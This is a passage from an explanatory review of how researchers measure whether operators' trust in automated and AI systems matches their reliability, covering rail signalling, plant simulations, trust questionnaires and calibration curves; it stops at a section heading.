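# Measuring whether operators' trust in AI matches its reliability

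## Trust, reliance and reliability: what is being compared

Trust calibration is the match between how much operators trust an automated system and how well it performs. An operator is anyone who uses or supervises such a system and can accept, check or override what it does. Too much trust leads operators to accept errors they could have caught, and too little leads them to reject help they could have used. Researchers in human factors, the study of people at work with machines, have tried to measure calibration since the 1980s, at first mostly in simulated industrial plants and more recently in decisions that people make with AI. Measuring it requires comparing three things that people conflate in everyday speech: how the operator feels about the system, what the operator does with it, and how often the system is right.

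On parts of the British rail network, for example, signallers work beside Automated Route Setting (ARS), a program that sets routes for timetabled trains and, when trains run late, chooses which goes first. ARS doesn't show which route it will set next, so signallers who doubt it have to step in beforehand, based on experience. They rarely turn ARS off. Far more often, they block it on one stretch of track or set a route before ARS does. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, observed 21 signallers in 24 sessions of 90 minutes, recording every five seconds what each was doing. They also had each signaller rate 19 statements about the system, ending with "I trust ARS".

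The ratings are evidence of trust, and the signallers' behaviour at their desks is evidence of reliance. Reliance means acting on a system's output, or leaving it to act, instead of doing the work oneself. Signallers intervened for between 1% and 19% of a session, and one did not use ARS at all. Reliability is the probability that ARS sets the right route, which Balfe and colleagues did not measure.

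Trust and reliance were partly related. Signallers who intervened less than their colleagues at the same workstation agreed more strongly that they trusted ARS and that they understood how it worked. This comparison included only 13 people. It tested 19 statements on three kinds of activity and found nine significant differences, where about three would be expected by chance. Reliance also varied for reasons nobody could find. The researchers watched one signaller at the same workstation on two trouble-free days, and the signaller intervened far more on one of them.

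These findings don't show whether the signaller who intervened most trusted ARS too little or knew its weaknesses. Balfe and colleagues class the interventions as disuse of the automation, but a signaller who prevents a bad route has used the system well. Distinguishing the two would require a record of the routes ARS was about to set and a judgement of whether each was a good one. That judgement is the ground truth, meaning the correct answer or actual outcome used to score an output.

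### From belief to reliance

*Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review in *Human Factors*, defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The agent can be a machine or another person. An operator does not need trust if they can see at once that an output is correct, or if they lose nothing when it is wrong.

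Earlier writers had disagreed about what trust is. Some treated it as an expectation about what another party will do, others as a willingness to be vulnerable to that party, and a few as the risky act itself. Lee and See sorted these definitions using Ajzen and Fishbein's framework from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. They classed trust as an attitude. For example, a signaller who has seen ARS hold an express behind a slow train might believe that ARS handles late running badly (belief), feel less confidence in it at that junction (attitude), plan to set the next route by hand (intention), and do so unless a phone call interrupts (behaviour).

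Lee and See kept the links separate because, if trust were defined as the behaviour, many other things that change the behaviour would count as trust too. An operator with several other jobs to do may leave a system running because they have no attention to spare for it. Another may trust the automation and intend to use it, but run out of time to switch it on or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Some operators deliberately let a system perform badly for a while to learn how it behaves.

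Self-confidence has received the most study. In experiments by John Lee and Neville Moray, operators tended to use manual control when their self-confidence was high and their trust in the automation was low, and to use the automation when their self-confidence was low. Self-confidence also mattered in a study of a car navigation aid, where the aid's errors reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a city they knew than in one they didn't. Lee and See describe an experiment in which people had more confidence in their own ability than in an automated aid, even though its performance was an exact copy of their own. Someone who saw only these people's choices would have concluded that the aid was poor or that they considered it poor.

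### Misuse, disuse and the diagram of trust

The standard terms for relying on automation too much or too little come from a 1997 article by Parasuraman and Riley. Misuse is overreliance, which can show up as poor monitoring or biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse, and they give false alarms as a common cause. They also use the term abuse for cases where designers and managers automate a job without regard to the people left in it. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Lee and See's example of disuse is a group of paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

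For a single output, overreliance means accepting it when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Accepting one error does not prove that the operator's general policy was bad. Lee and See acknowledge that relying on imperfect automation can be appropriate even though some outcomes will be wrong, because checking everything also takes time and effort.

Misuse and disuse stem at least partly from a mismatch between trust and what the system can do. Lee and See describe this mismatch with three properties. Calibration is how closely the level of trust corresponds to the level of capability. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Specificity, which can be functional or temporal, is how far trust attaches to a particular part or moment instead of to the system as a whole. An operator whose trust has high functional specificity trusts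 an autopilot's altitude hold and its landing mode to different degrees if their capabilities differ. With high temporal specificity, trust follows even short-term changes in capability, such as when weather degrades a sensor.

One diagram can show both calibration and resolution, with the automation's capability on the horizontal axis and trust on the vertical. Trust equals capability along the diagonal. The area above the diagonal represents overtrust, which may lead to misuse, and the area below it represents distrust, which may lead to disuse. Resolution is poor when a wide range of capability maps onto a narrow range of trust.

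The axes have no units, but a point can lie on the diagonal only if trust and capability share a scale. An operator's estimate that the AI "is right 80% of the time" can be compared with a success rate, but a rating of 4 on a five-point scale cannot, because nobody has established which success rate should correspond to a 4. Resolution can be assessed without a shared scale, because checking whether trust rises with capability only requires that each can be ranked.

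### Two operators who strain the definitions

Suppose a system gives 100 answers, of which 80 are correct, and the operator believes that about 80% are correct but cannot tell which. On average, this operator's trust matches the system's reliability. If the operator accepts every answer, 80 decisions are right and 20 errors get through. If the operator instead accepts 80 answers picked at random, to match the 80% figure, the expected result is 64 correct answers accepted and 4 wrong ones rejected, so only 68 decisions are right, and 16 correct answers are rejected.

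This operator lacks resolution, meaning trust that differs between more and less reliable cases. Better functional specificity would supply it if the errors cluster in one function, and better temporal specificity would if they cluster in certain conditions. Suppose that 50 of the answers concern routine cases, with 48 correct, and 50 concern unusual ones, with 32 correct. An operator who knows this can use all the checking time on the unusual cases, which contain 18 of the 20 errors. The second operator's average trust is still 80%, so a measure that reports only averages would give both operators the same score.

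The opposite case is an operator who relies heavily on a system they distrust. Balfe and colleagues cite research on a simulated plant in which participants turned to the automation during faults, when they could no longer manage by hand, even though its reliability was low. There is a milder example in air traffic control. *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems*, a 2003 literature review by EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, notes that controllers had come to accept and rely on the short-term conflict alert, which warns that two aircraft may come too close, despite known problems with its reliability. The review attributes this to the controllers' understanding of the tool's limits and of what they gained from it.

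Such an operator may be making no mistake. Suppose success is worth V, using the automation succeeds with probability p and takes effort c, and working by hand succeeds with probability q and takes effort d. If a failure does the same harm either way, relying on the automation is the better choice when pV − c is greater than qV − d. Of these quantities, trust in the system concerns only p. An overloaded plant operator with p = 0.6 and q = 0.4 can have a low but accurate opinion of the automation and still be right to use it every time.

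Appropriate trust and appropriate reliance therefore need separate tests, but studies have often used one test for both. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2024) found no agreed definition of appropriate trust and frequent confusion between it and appropriate reliance. The confusion dates back to at least 1994, when Bauhs and Cooke, in one of the first studies to use the term "trust calibration", defined it as a relation between the user's reliance and the system's reliability, without reference to the user's attitude. Yet their study also provided good evidence for separating trust from reliance, because information about an expert system helped users match their confidence to its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

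### Reliable at what, and when

Reliability is better understood as the probability that a system performs a given task correctly, under given conditions and by a given definition of correct, than as a property of the machine alone.

Balfe and colleagues separate two senses of reliability. A system can be reliable in that it does not break down, or in that it makes good decisions, which they call competence. Their questionnaire asked signallers about both, with one statement on whether automatic route setting (ARS) is always available and others on how it performs under normal and disturbed conditions. An ARS that never crashes and handles an ordinary afternoon well, but handles a signal failure badly, has at least three different levels of reliability, and a signaller's trust may match one of them but be far from the others.

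The definition of success matters as much as the conditions do. The EUROCONTROL review distinguishes a false alarm, which sounds for no apparent reason, from a nuisance alert, which is technically correct but useless because the controller already has the situation under control. An engineer who scores alerts against their specification counts a nuisance alert as a success, but a controller who has just lost two seconds to it probably does not. If the controller's trust is lower than the engineer's reliability figure, calling that undertrust may be a mistake, because the two define success differently.

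It is also difficult to judge whether an operator was right to trust one particular answer. The answer is either right or wrong, and it has a reliability only as a member of some class, such as "routes set by ARS during disruption". Its reliability therefore depends on the class chosen. This may be one reason why findings about trust and reliability do not transfer well between systems. Lee and See report evidence that trust falls steeply once reliability drops below some level, but the estimates of that level were 90%, 70% and 60% in different studies. Lee and See attribute this variation to differences in system and context.

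### The pasteurisation plant

The EUROCONTROL review traces empirical work on trust in machines to Moray's group at Toronto, and in particular to the doctoral research of Bonnie Muir, who in 1987 published a model of how users might calibrate their trust in decision aids. Muir's experiments indicated that what operators chiefly meant by trusting a machine was that they expected it to do its job properly. In 1996 Muir and Moray reported a high positive correlation between operators' trust in automation and their use of it, and an inverse one between trust and monitoring: the less they trusted it, the more they watched it. (Balfe and colleagues looked for a difference in trust between signallers who monitored a lot and those who monitored little, and found none.)

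Lee and Moray continued this work with a simulated pasteurisation plant, whose operators could run its controllers automatically or by hand and rated their trust during the simulation. In the experiment they published in 1992, they introduced faults into the simulation. Trust fell gradually, and rose gradually after a fault cleared. When a fault persisted, trust kept falling until operators understood the fault and learned to work around it. Trust did not recover completely even when the automation improved. Lee and See suggest this is because operators who have switched to manual control no longer see what the automation would have done, so they miss evidence that might restore their trust.

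Lee and See summarise the pattern as a first-order differential equation. In its simplest version, an initial loss of trust A shrinks to A·e^(−t/τ) after time t, where the time constant τ measures how slowly trust adjusts to events. A short τ means high temporal specificity. It is not quite settled how short τ was in practice. Lee's 1992 dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, based on four experiments with the plant, found that the effects of faults were spread over several trials. According to the EUROCONTROL review, however, the resulting model gives weight only to the last one or two experiences. On either account, trust in the plant depended on recent feedback, which was plentiful.

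Lee's dissertation also fitted a time-series model to operators' choices between automatic and manual control. Trust, self-confidence and a term for each operator's individual bias explained 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in the use of three automatic controllers. That is a strong result for a psychological model, although some of the variance is explained by the bias term rather than by trust.

The plant studies gave mixed results on how specific operators' trust is. Muir and Moray found that distrust of a pump's faulty display spread to the same pump's control system, which worked properly, but not to separate pumps of the same kind. So operators distinguished between machines better than between the functions of one machine. A small fault with unpredictable effects also damaged trust more than a large but constant error did, which fits poorly with the idea that trust tracks reliability.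 An operator can compensate for a pump that always delivers 10% too little. Whether a drop in trust after a small erratic fault counts as miscalibration depends, again, on how the scorer defines success.

Much later research kept the basic design of the plant experiments, even when the task no longer involved pumps. The experimenter decides how reliable the aid will be, and therefore knows which outputs are wrong. Participants work through many similar trials and usually learn soon after each one how it turned out. The aid's behaviour follows a schedule, which the experimenter changes to see whether trust or reliance changes with it. This design allows clean comparisons, but Balfe and colleagues describe several limitations: the participants are mostly novices who have used the system only briefly, their incentives are substitutes for real ones, and the automation is typically either on or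 off, without the partial interventions that make up much of a signaller's work.

Most of this arrangement is unavailable for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, including agents that carry out long tasks. No experimenter sets the reliability of such a model on a new kind of task, and its developer may replace it before anyone has finished estimating its reliability. The trials are no longer alike, since one operator may use the same model for a contract and a data analysis on the same day. Ground truth is scarce or late, since feedback on a research plan can take months, and experts may still disagree about it then. Researchers can still ask operators how much they trust the model and observe what they accept, check and override. But, as in the signalling study, they have no reliability figure to compare with these measurements.

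### Whether calibration is the right aim

Some researchers conclude that comparing trust with reliability is a mistake for much of what people now do with AI. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail, in fog, with a storm coming. A decision aid recommends the left path as the shorter one, which it is. But the path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and injures their head. The recommendation was correct and the hiker's trust in it was warranted, yet neither fact is much help in judging whether the hiker decided well. It might have been better to wait for the fog to lift or turn back.

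Benk and Sokol base their argument on a distinction from decision theory between small worlds, where someone can list the options, the possible states and the consequences, and large worlds, where nobody can. They argue that calibration assumes a small world in three ways. Someone must know which outputs are correct. The benchmark must stay fixed, although an AI system may change the beliefs and goals by which its user judges it. And the decision must already be framed, so that the only question left is whether to accept the advice. They think many experiments meet these conditions by turning a large-world problem into a bad small-world one without saying so. They would prefer research on how people and AI tools work out together what the problem is and what remains uncertain about it.

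Benk and Sokol take up a reply from Ziyang Guo and colleagues, who in 2024 grounded reliance in statistical decision theory. Researchers using this approach write down the payoffs, work out what an ideally rational user would do with the available information, and measure how far real users fall short. On this view, calibration research is too loosely formulated, and the solution is to state the decision problem properly before running the study. Benk and Sokol answer that this works only once the problem is already settled, which is the point in dispute. Their answer seems right as far as it goes, because a person with an ill-defined problem does not have known payoffs or an optimal benchmark.

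A better reply starts from Lee and See's definition of trust, which refers to the operator's goals. The hiker's goal was presumably to get home unhurt. The hiker had good reason to trust the aid to judge distance, but mistook that for a reason to trust it as a guide to safety. In Lee and See's 2004 vocabulary, this is a failure of functional specificity. Separating the aid's functions also suggests how much of the method can still be used in a large world. A legal strategy may have no correct answer, but one can check whether the cases it cites exist and whether they support the points for which the model cites them. For parts like these, one can still compare trust with reliability.

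The reply offers no help where the system has shifted the user's own goals. Success on the checkable parts may also be a poor guide to the quality of the whole, because nobody has shown that a model with accurate citations also has good judgement. Benk and Sokol claim less than their title suggests. They accept calibration for well-defined problems but object to its use as a general-purpose standard. The remaining disagreement is largely about how much of a given task has an answer that someone can check, which has to be determined task by task.

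## Trust questionnaires and ratings

Even when a task has answers that someone can check, comparing trust with reliability requires a measure of trust, and most researchers get one by asking people how much they trust the system. The questionnaire researchers use most comes from *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998), a report for the US Air Force that is usually dated 2000, when it became a journal article. Jian and colleagues grouped words that people link with trust, found one cluster for trust and one for distrust, and drew 12 statements from them. Respondents rate each statement, such as "The system is deceptive" or "I am confident in the system", from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). To get a single score, researchers usually reverse the ratings of the distrust statements and average all 12.

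### Long scales, short scales and single questions

The scale is popular despite doubts about how it was built. Expert reviewers for the HRI Scale Database, a catalogue of questionnaires for research on people and robots, note that Jian and colleagues did not report how they turned words into statements, and that it is unclear whether they tested the statements. The word clusters behind the scale also seem to match those for trust between people, which may be why operators have to rate whether a machine such as a pump controller is deceptive.

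Later scales started from theory. Lee and See had divided the grounds for trust into performance (how well the system does its job), process (how it works) and purpose (why someone built it). Körber's 19-statement questionnaire (2019) touches on all three. The HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025) lists its statements, including "The system works reliably" (performance), "The system state was always clear to me" (process) and "The developers are trustworthy" (purpose). The nine statements in the Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST) cover only how well users think they understand the system and how well they think it performs. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues name TOAST in *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (2021) as one of the few scales whose makers deliberately based them on a model of trust.

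Answering 12 or 19 statements interrupts the work, so researchers tend to give a long questionnaire once, at the end of a session. To track changes in trust, they need something quicker. Razin and Feigh (2023), in *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model*, report that a single question about how much someone trusts the system is still common, as are pairs of questions, such as one about trust in the automation and one about self-confidence. Some experimenters use a slider or a "trust meter". *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) offers a three-statement version of the Jian scale as a compromise. It predicted people's intentions to follow an AI's recommendations much as the full 12 statements did. Researchers often make up their own single questions, and Kohn and colleagues complain that nobody has validated most of these.

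Frequent ratings can pick up differences that a questionnaire at the end misses. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (explainable AI), Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 people in the UK the output of an AI system that judges whether a skin lesion is melanoma. Each participant saw one of five sets of 15 cases, and the AI did better on some sets than on others. For each case, participants used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy. They also filled in a 30-item trust questionnaire before and after seeing the cases. The set that a participant saw explained 6.4% of the variance in the case-by-case trust ratings, but only 0.2% of the variance in the final questionnaire scores.

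### What a score mixes together

Kohn and colleagues distinguish trust from three things that studies often measure in its place: the user's perception of the system's qualities, the user's general propensity to trust, and the user's behaviour. Questionnaires can mix the first two with trust. Körber's questionnaire includes "I already know similar systems", which is about the user's experience, and "One should be careful with unfamiliar automated systems", which is about the user's outlook. Researchers can analyse such groups of statements separately. But in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, a survey of 96 papers, Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) found that few do, even when the scale allows it.

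In one experiment in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, 270 people read a short description of a self-driving car, a virtual assistant or a medical diagnosis app that performed either well or badly. Scores on the Jian scale were 1.6 to 1.9 standard deviations higher for the systems that performed well. In a second experiment, another 270 people read about systems that differed in integrity, meaning whether they operate fairly and in line with the user's goals. The difference was about as large, at 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations. The paper treats both results as evidence that the scale is valid, and for trust in general they are. But they make scores hard to compare with reliability, because a low score may come from doubts about whose interests the system serves rather than about how often it is right.

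The same work found that the statements fall into two groups, trust and distrust, which do not behave like opposite ends of a single scale. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues found the same in an online experiment with 1,485 people, and argue for measuring the two separately. For example, a user may fully trust a chatbot's arithmetic but deeply distrust the company behind it. Averaging the statements would give this user the same middling score as someone with no strong views.

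Researchers often defend a scale by reporting Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that rises towards 1 as each respondent's answers become more consistent across the statements. For the Jian scale it was 0.94 in both experiments. Razin and Feigh point out that alpha assumes the statements all measure one thing, that it grows with the number of statements, and that values above 0.9 or 0.95 can be a sign of redundancy. A high alpha therefore doesn't show that the scale's 12 statements measure trust, or that they measure only trust.

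The original scale also skews towards positive ratings, according to a 2019 conference paper that tested it, *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*. The paper's literature search found at least 100 reports that had used the scale unaltered. Altering the scale creates a different problem, because changing a validated questionnaire easily undoes the validation, as *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification of the "Trust in Automated Systems Scale"* (2025) warns. A constant upward skew would matter little in a study that compares two systems on the same form, but it would seriously weaken any claim that users trust a single system too much.

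### The units problem

Suppose an operator rates their trust in a system at 5 out of 7, and the system is right 80% of the time. Dividing 5 by 7 gives 71%, and stretching the scale so that 1 becomes 0% and 7 becomes 100% gives 67%. There is no basis for either conversion, so a result below 80% doesn't show that the operator trusts the system too little. The operator may believe the system is nearly always right and be saving 6 and 7 for a system they would leave running overnight.

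Comparing a questionnaire score with a system's reliability requires putting both on the same scale, and the choice of conversion can change whether people appear to trust the system too much or too little. Participants in the study by Ventura and colleagues ended with an average trust score of 3.89 on a scale from 1 to 5. Rescaling so that 1 becomes 0 and 5 becomes 1 gives 0.72, close to the 0.73 that Ventura and colleagues report, while dividing by 5 gives 0.78. If the system were right 75% of the time, 0.72 would indicate undertrust and 0.78 would indicate overtrust. Wischnewski and colleagues conclude that no direct comparison is possible.

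A trust rating of 70 on a slider from 0 to 100 does not have to mean "right 70% of the time". Ventura and colleagues asked participants to rate trust, trustworthiness and estimated accuracy, and the answers were almost the same, with averages of 70, 70 and 72 and correlations between 0.87 and 0.93. This might mean that people express trust as an accuracy estimate when given such a scale. Ventura and colleagues lean towards a different explanation, that participants could not reliably tell the three questions apart. The data fit both explanations. If the first is right, a researcher may as well ask for the accuracy estimate and leave trust out.

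It is also unclear which success rate trust scores should be compared with. Ventura and colleagues tried six benchmarks, including the system's overall accuracy, its accuracy on the cases each participant saw, and its recall (the share of actual melanomas that it caught). The average slider rating did not differ significantly from the system's accuracy on the cases participants saw, while the questionnaire score was closest to recall. Ventura and colleagues suspect that some of this agreement is due to chance, which seems likely because an average around 0.7 has a fair chance of being close to one of six benchmarks.

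### Three ways of matching trust with reliability

Wischnewski and colleagues included a study in their survey only if it measured trust, defined or manipulated the system's capability, and matched the two. They kept 96 of more than 1,000 papers, and these studies match trust with capability in three ways.

Most studies compare average ratings of more and less reliable systems, and call trust calibrated if the more reliable systems get higher ratings. One experiment, for example, gave participants a system that was right 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. Other studies correlate ratings with reliability and treat a stronger correlation as better calibration. Both methods avoid the units problem, but they share a weakness. In a hypothetical example, two groups of operators each work with three systems and estimate how many of the next 100 outputs will be correct.

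| Correct outputs per 100 | Group A expects | Error | Group B expects | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 80 | +20 | 45 | −15 |
| 70 | 88 | +18 | 53 | −17 |
| 80 | 96 | +16 | 61 | −19 |

In both groups, expectations rise by 8 points for every 10 points of reliability, and the correlation is 1. The differences in average trust between systems are also the same. But Group A overtrusts every system, while Group B undertrusts every one. The error is visible because the operators gave their trust in the same units as reliability. On a seven-point scale, both groups might well have answered 4, 5 and 6, and no analysis of those answers could have told the groups apart.

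Wischnewski and colleagues acknowledge this limit when researchers compare average ratings, and advise against that method. They regard correlation as an improvement because it quantifies the relation between trust and reliability. But a correlation measures something closer to resolution than to calibration. Adding 20 points to every rating leaves it unchanged, so it is no better than a difference between averages at detecting overtrust.

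The third method measures how far behaviour departs from the ideal, without using ratings. In one experiment in the survey, participants searched images for dangerous vehicles and could check each image themselves or leave it to an automated aid, earning credit for speed and accuracy. The experimenters could calculate the best number of images to delegate for a given level of reliability. Delegating more than that, say 18, might count as overtrust, and delegating fewer, say 10, as undertrust. Of the 96 papers in the survey, 18 included a measure of this kind. Unlike the other two methods, it can show both the direction and the size of the error. But it measures reliance, which, as Wischnewski and colleagues note, may only reflect a wish to save work. It also requires a task where the ideal can be calculated and the user can decline the system's help case by case, which a passenger in a self-driving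 car cannot do.

Ventura and colleagues approached the question more directly by subtracting the benchmark from the rating and analysing the gap. For the slider ratings of trust, the set of cases that a participant saw explained 6.4% of the variance in the ratings themselves and, on average across the benchmarks, 30.6% of the variance in the gap. They take the increase as a sign that participants noticed how good the predictions were, but arithmetic alone could account for much of the increase. If every participant had moved every slider to 70, the ratings would not have reflected the quality of the predictions, but the gap would still have been +10 for a set with 60% accuracy and −10 for a set with 80%. The set of cases would then have explained all of the variance in the gap.

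None of the 96 papers reported a field study. Wischnewski and colleagues counted 61 laboratory studies and 40 online studies. Of the laboratory studies, 29 reported recruiting students and eight reported recruiting experts. The survey attributes the absence of field studies to the effort they take. Its inclusion criteria may also have contributed, since an experimenter can set a system's reliability in a laboratory, but someone has to measure it in a workplace.

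### Trust sensitivity

A researcher who follows the same people across several levels of reliability can ask how much each person's trust moves. Merritt, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Are Well-calibrated Users Effective Users?*, called this trust sensitivity. One way to picture it is as the slope *b* in

trust = *a* + *b* × reliability,

fitted separately for each operator. The slope carries information that a correlation discards. An operator whose estimates go from 80 to 81 to 82 as reliability goes from 60% to 70% to 80% has a correlation of 1 and a slope of only 0.1. If trust and reliability share a scale, perfect calibration means a slope of 1 and an intercept *a* of zero. On a seven-point scale there is no correct slope, so more sensitivity is better only up to a point that nobody can locate. Merritt and colleagues recognised the difficulty themselves, warning that very sensitive people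 might be overreacting to changes in reliability.

*Individual Differences in the Calibration of Trust in Automation* (Pop and colleagues, 2014) suggests that the warning was justified. In its experiment, 225 participants searched 200 X-ray images of luggage for weapons with the help of an automated aid. The aid's reliability fell from 100% to 80% for one group, rose from 60% to 80% for another, and stayed at 80% for a third. People who had expected automation to be trustworthy were more sensitive to changes in both directions. According to Wischnewski and colleagues, however, their trust was more appropriate than other people's only when reliability rose. Together, the two accounts suggest that when the aid got worse, these people's trust changed more than other people's but was no more appropriate.

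Their extra sensitivity also depended on what they thought had caused the errors, and it disappeared when Pop and colleagues manipulated that belief. Pop and colleagues argue that attributing errors to something outside the automation helps people understand in which situations it will be less reliable. A change in ratings may therefore reflect people's beliefs about why the system failed as much as how often it failed.

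### How ratings follow changes in reliability

*Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems*, a 2024 review, reports that users are more sensitive to moderate or large differences in reliability than to small ones. In an experiment by Yu and colleagues (2019) with a simple decision aid, participants' trust started at different levels and moved towards the aid's actual accuracy over a series of interactions. Trust rose if the aid was right more than 70% of the time and fell if it was right less often.

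Users find it harder to judge a system's reliability when it changes. Wischnewski and colleagues describe a study in which users reacted rather slowly to such changes. Users who had seen an aid drop from perfect to 80% reliability thought it less reliable than users who had seen it perform at 80% all along. When an aid improved, their perception rose by less than its reliability did. Two operators can therefore rate the same system differently because one of them used it when it was more reliable. The survey also found that people tended to trust unreliable systems too much and reliable ones too little, as if they were pulling their ratings towards the middle.

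Trust ratings sometimes do not change when an aid's reliability does. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, gave participants a colour-identification task and an aid whose reliability either rose from 50% to 100% or fell from 100% to 50%. They found no difference in trust between the two groups at any stage, but participants' behaviour followed the aid's reliability. A researcher who had collected only the ratings would have wrongly concluded that participants had missed the change.

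Trust ratings can also change when reliability does not. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, people who were told the false-alarm rate of a target-recognition aid trusted it more than those who were not, whether the rate was high or low. The rate made no difference to trust, perhaps because the experimenters held the aid's overall reliability constant. Another experiment, cited by Wischnewski and colleagues, found that false alarms reduce perceived trustworthiness more than misses do. If that holds, an aid whose errors are false alarms will get lower ratings than one whose errors are misses, even if both are wrong equally often.

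A steady trust rating isn't evidence of calibration. *Trust in automated vehicles* (Walker, Forster and colleagues, 2023) describes an on-road study of 15 drivers who were new to adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. Each drove a fixed route ten times over two months. Their trust ratings on the Jian scale rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off after the fifth. The drivers had read about the system's limits in the manual beforehand, but the limits they never met on the road dropped out of their mental model of the system. Their trust settled while their knowledge of when the system would fail got worse. Walker and colleagues conclude that researchers should measure experience by the variety of situations a driver has met, not by hours or kilometres.

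Experience also does little to improve calibration if users cannot see outcomes. Ventura and colleagues found no evidence that calibration improved over their 15 cases, but their statistical models of calibration over time did not give reliable estimates, which weakens this evidence. Participants could see the AI's confidence and judge whether its explanation looked sensible, but they had no way to learn whether a lesion was melanoma.

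### Asking users whether their trust is calibrated

A simpler method is to ask users to judge their own calibration. In *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, Rehman (2026) surveyed 342 people in South Korea in May and June 2026. Each thought of one AI system they had used and rated statements about it from 1 to 5. Three statements measured "trust calibration", by which Rehman means the user's own judgement that their trust matches the system's performance and that they can tell when to trust it. People who trusted their system more were more likely to think their trust was well calibrated (standardised coefficient 0.63, where 1 would be a perfect relation), and those who did reported relying on the system more (0.60).

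Rehman did not measure how well any of the systems performed or record which systems people had in mind, and rightly calls the result perceived calibration, because users compare their trust with the performance they believe in. Suppose a system is right 70% of the time, and one user believes this while another believes it is right 95% of the time. Both can sincerely agree that their trust matches its performance. A user who thought their trust was too high would presumably already have lowered it, so the question mostly measures the user's opinion of the system a second time, along with their confidence in that opinion.

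The positive link between trust and perceived calibration is itself a reason to doubt that perceived calibration reflects real calibration. If calibration means how closely trust matches the system's real performance, more trust improves it for people who trust too little and worsens it for people who trust too much. Most of Rehman's respondents may have undertrusted their systems, in which case the link could reflect real calibration. Rehman offers a simpler explanation, that people who trust a system feel sure of their trust even when it is excessive, and notes that only independent measures of performance could distinguish the two explanations.

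Walker and colleagues defend assessing calibration over measuring it. They argue that judging the balance between trust and capability reveals more about how and why people use automation than an objective measurement would. One of their examples is a driver who gets ready to take the wheel because they expect the car is about to ask them to. An observer can recognise this as good calibration only if they know whether the car then asked, so the judgement still depends on a record, however informal, of what the system did.

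Users' ratings of their own calibration may still be useful. If users who say they can tell when to trust a system accept more of its correct answers and fewer of its wrong ones than other users do, a three-statement questionnaire would be a quick way to find out who needs training. Testing this would first require scoring the system's answers as correct or wrong.

### What ratings need

Researchers can collect trust ratings without knowing any outcomes, but they need many known outcomes to interpret the ratings as calibration, unless an experimenter has set the system's reliability. To compare ratings of two systems, a researcher first has to know that one is more reliable. With the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), telling a system that is right 60% of the time from one that is right 80% of the time takes about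 80 scored cases from each. Telling 70% from 80% takes about 290 from each. Fifteen cases, as in the skin-lesion study, are enough to establish what a participant experienced but far too few to measure the system's reliability, because a system that is right 80% of the time will usually get anywhere from 9 to 15 of them right.

A trust question has to name the function and conditions it asks about, so that reliability can be measured on the same kind of cases the operator had in mind. "How much do you trust the system to read this kind of scan?" can be matched to a success rate, but "How much do you trust the system?" usually can't. To detect overtrust, and not only a difference between systems, a researcher also has to ask for an answer in the units of reliability, such as how many of the next 100 outputs the operator expects to be correct.

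Researchers can work with outcomes that arrive late, because they can store the ratings and score the cases afterward. Operators, however, need to see outcomes before their next rating, or they have no basis for adjusting their trust. The system also has to stay the same throughout. If its developer changes it between the ratings and the scored cases, the two describe different systems. Because ratings lag behind reliability, the system should also have been stable for some time before the first rating that counts. In the cruise-control study, ratings took five drives to catch up, and that system had only one function.

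## Calibration curves from people's probability judgements

Instead of asking operators how much they trust a system, researchers ask "How likely is this output to be correct?" The answer is a probability, so unlike a trust score, it is in the same units as the system's success rate. If an operator judges each output in a set to be 80% likely to be correct and only 60% of them are, the operator overestimates their accuracy by 20 percentage points. Each answer expresses a belief about one output, which is only part of what shapes trust.

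### Building the curve

For each output, the operator states a probability before learning the outcome, and someone then scores the output as right or wrong. The researcher sorts the judgements into groups, such as 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.7. Each group becomes one point on a graph, with its average stated probability on the horizontal axis and the share of its outputs that were correct on the vertical axis. Points on the diagonal show good calibration, and points below it show overconfidence. (Lee and See put trust on the vertical axis, so in their diagram overtrust is above the diagonal.)

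Suppose an operator judges 100 outputs. They give 50 of them a 0.9 probability of being right, and 35 are. They give the other 50 a 0.6 probability, and 30 are right. On the curve, the first group is a point at 0.9 across and 0.7 up, well below the diagonal, and the second is a point at 0.6 across and 0.6 up, on the diagonal.

The question has to define "correct", especially for long outputs. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users about confidence percentages displayed with an answer. Some took the percentage as the chance that the response was correct. Others took it as the proportion of the response that was accurate, or that came from the cited source, and several changed their interpretation during the interview. Operators who give their own percentages may be just as inconsistent. If a report makes 20 claims, each with an independent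 90% chance of being correct, the expected share of correct claims is 90%, but the chance that all 20 are correct is about 12%.

### Scoring the judgements

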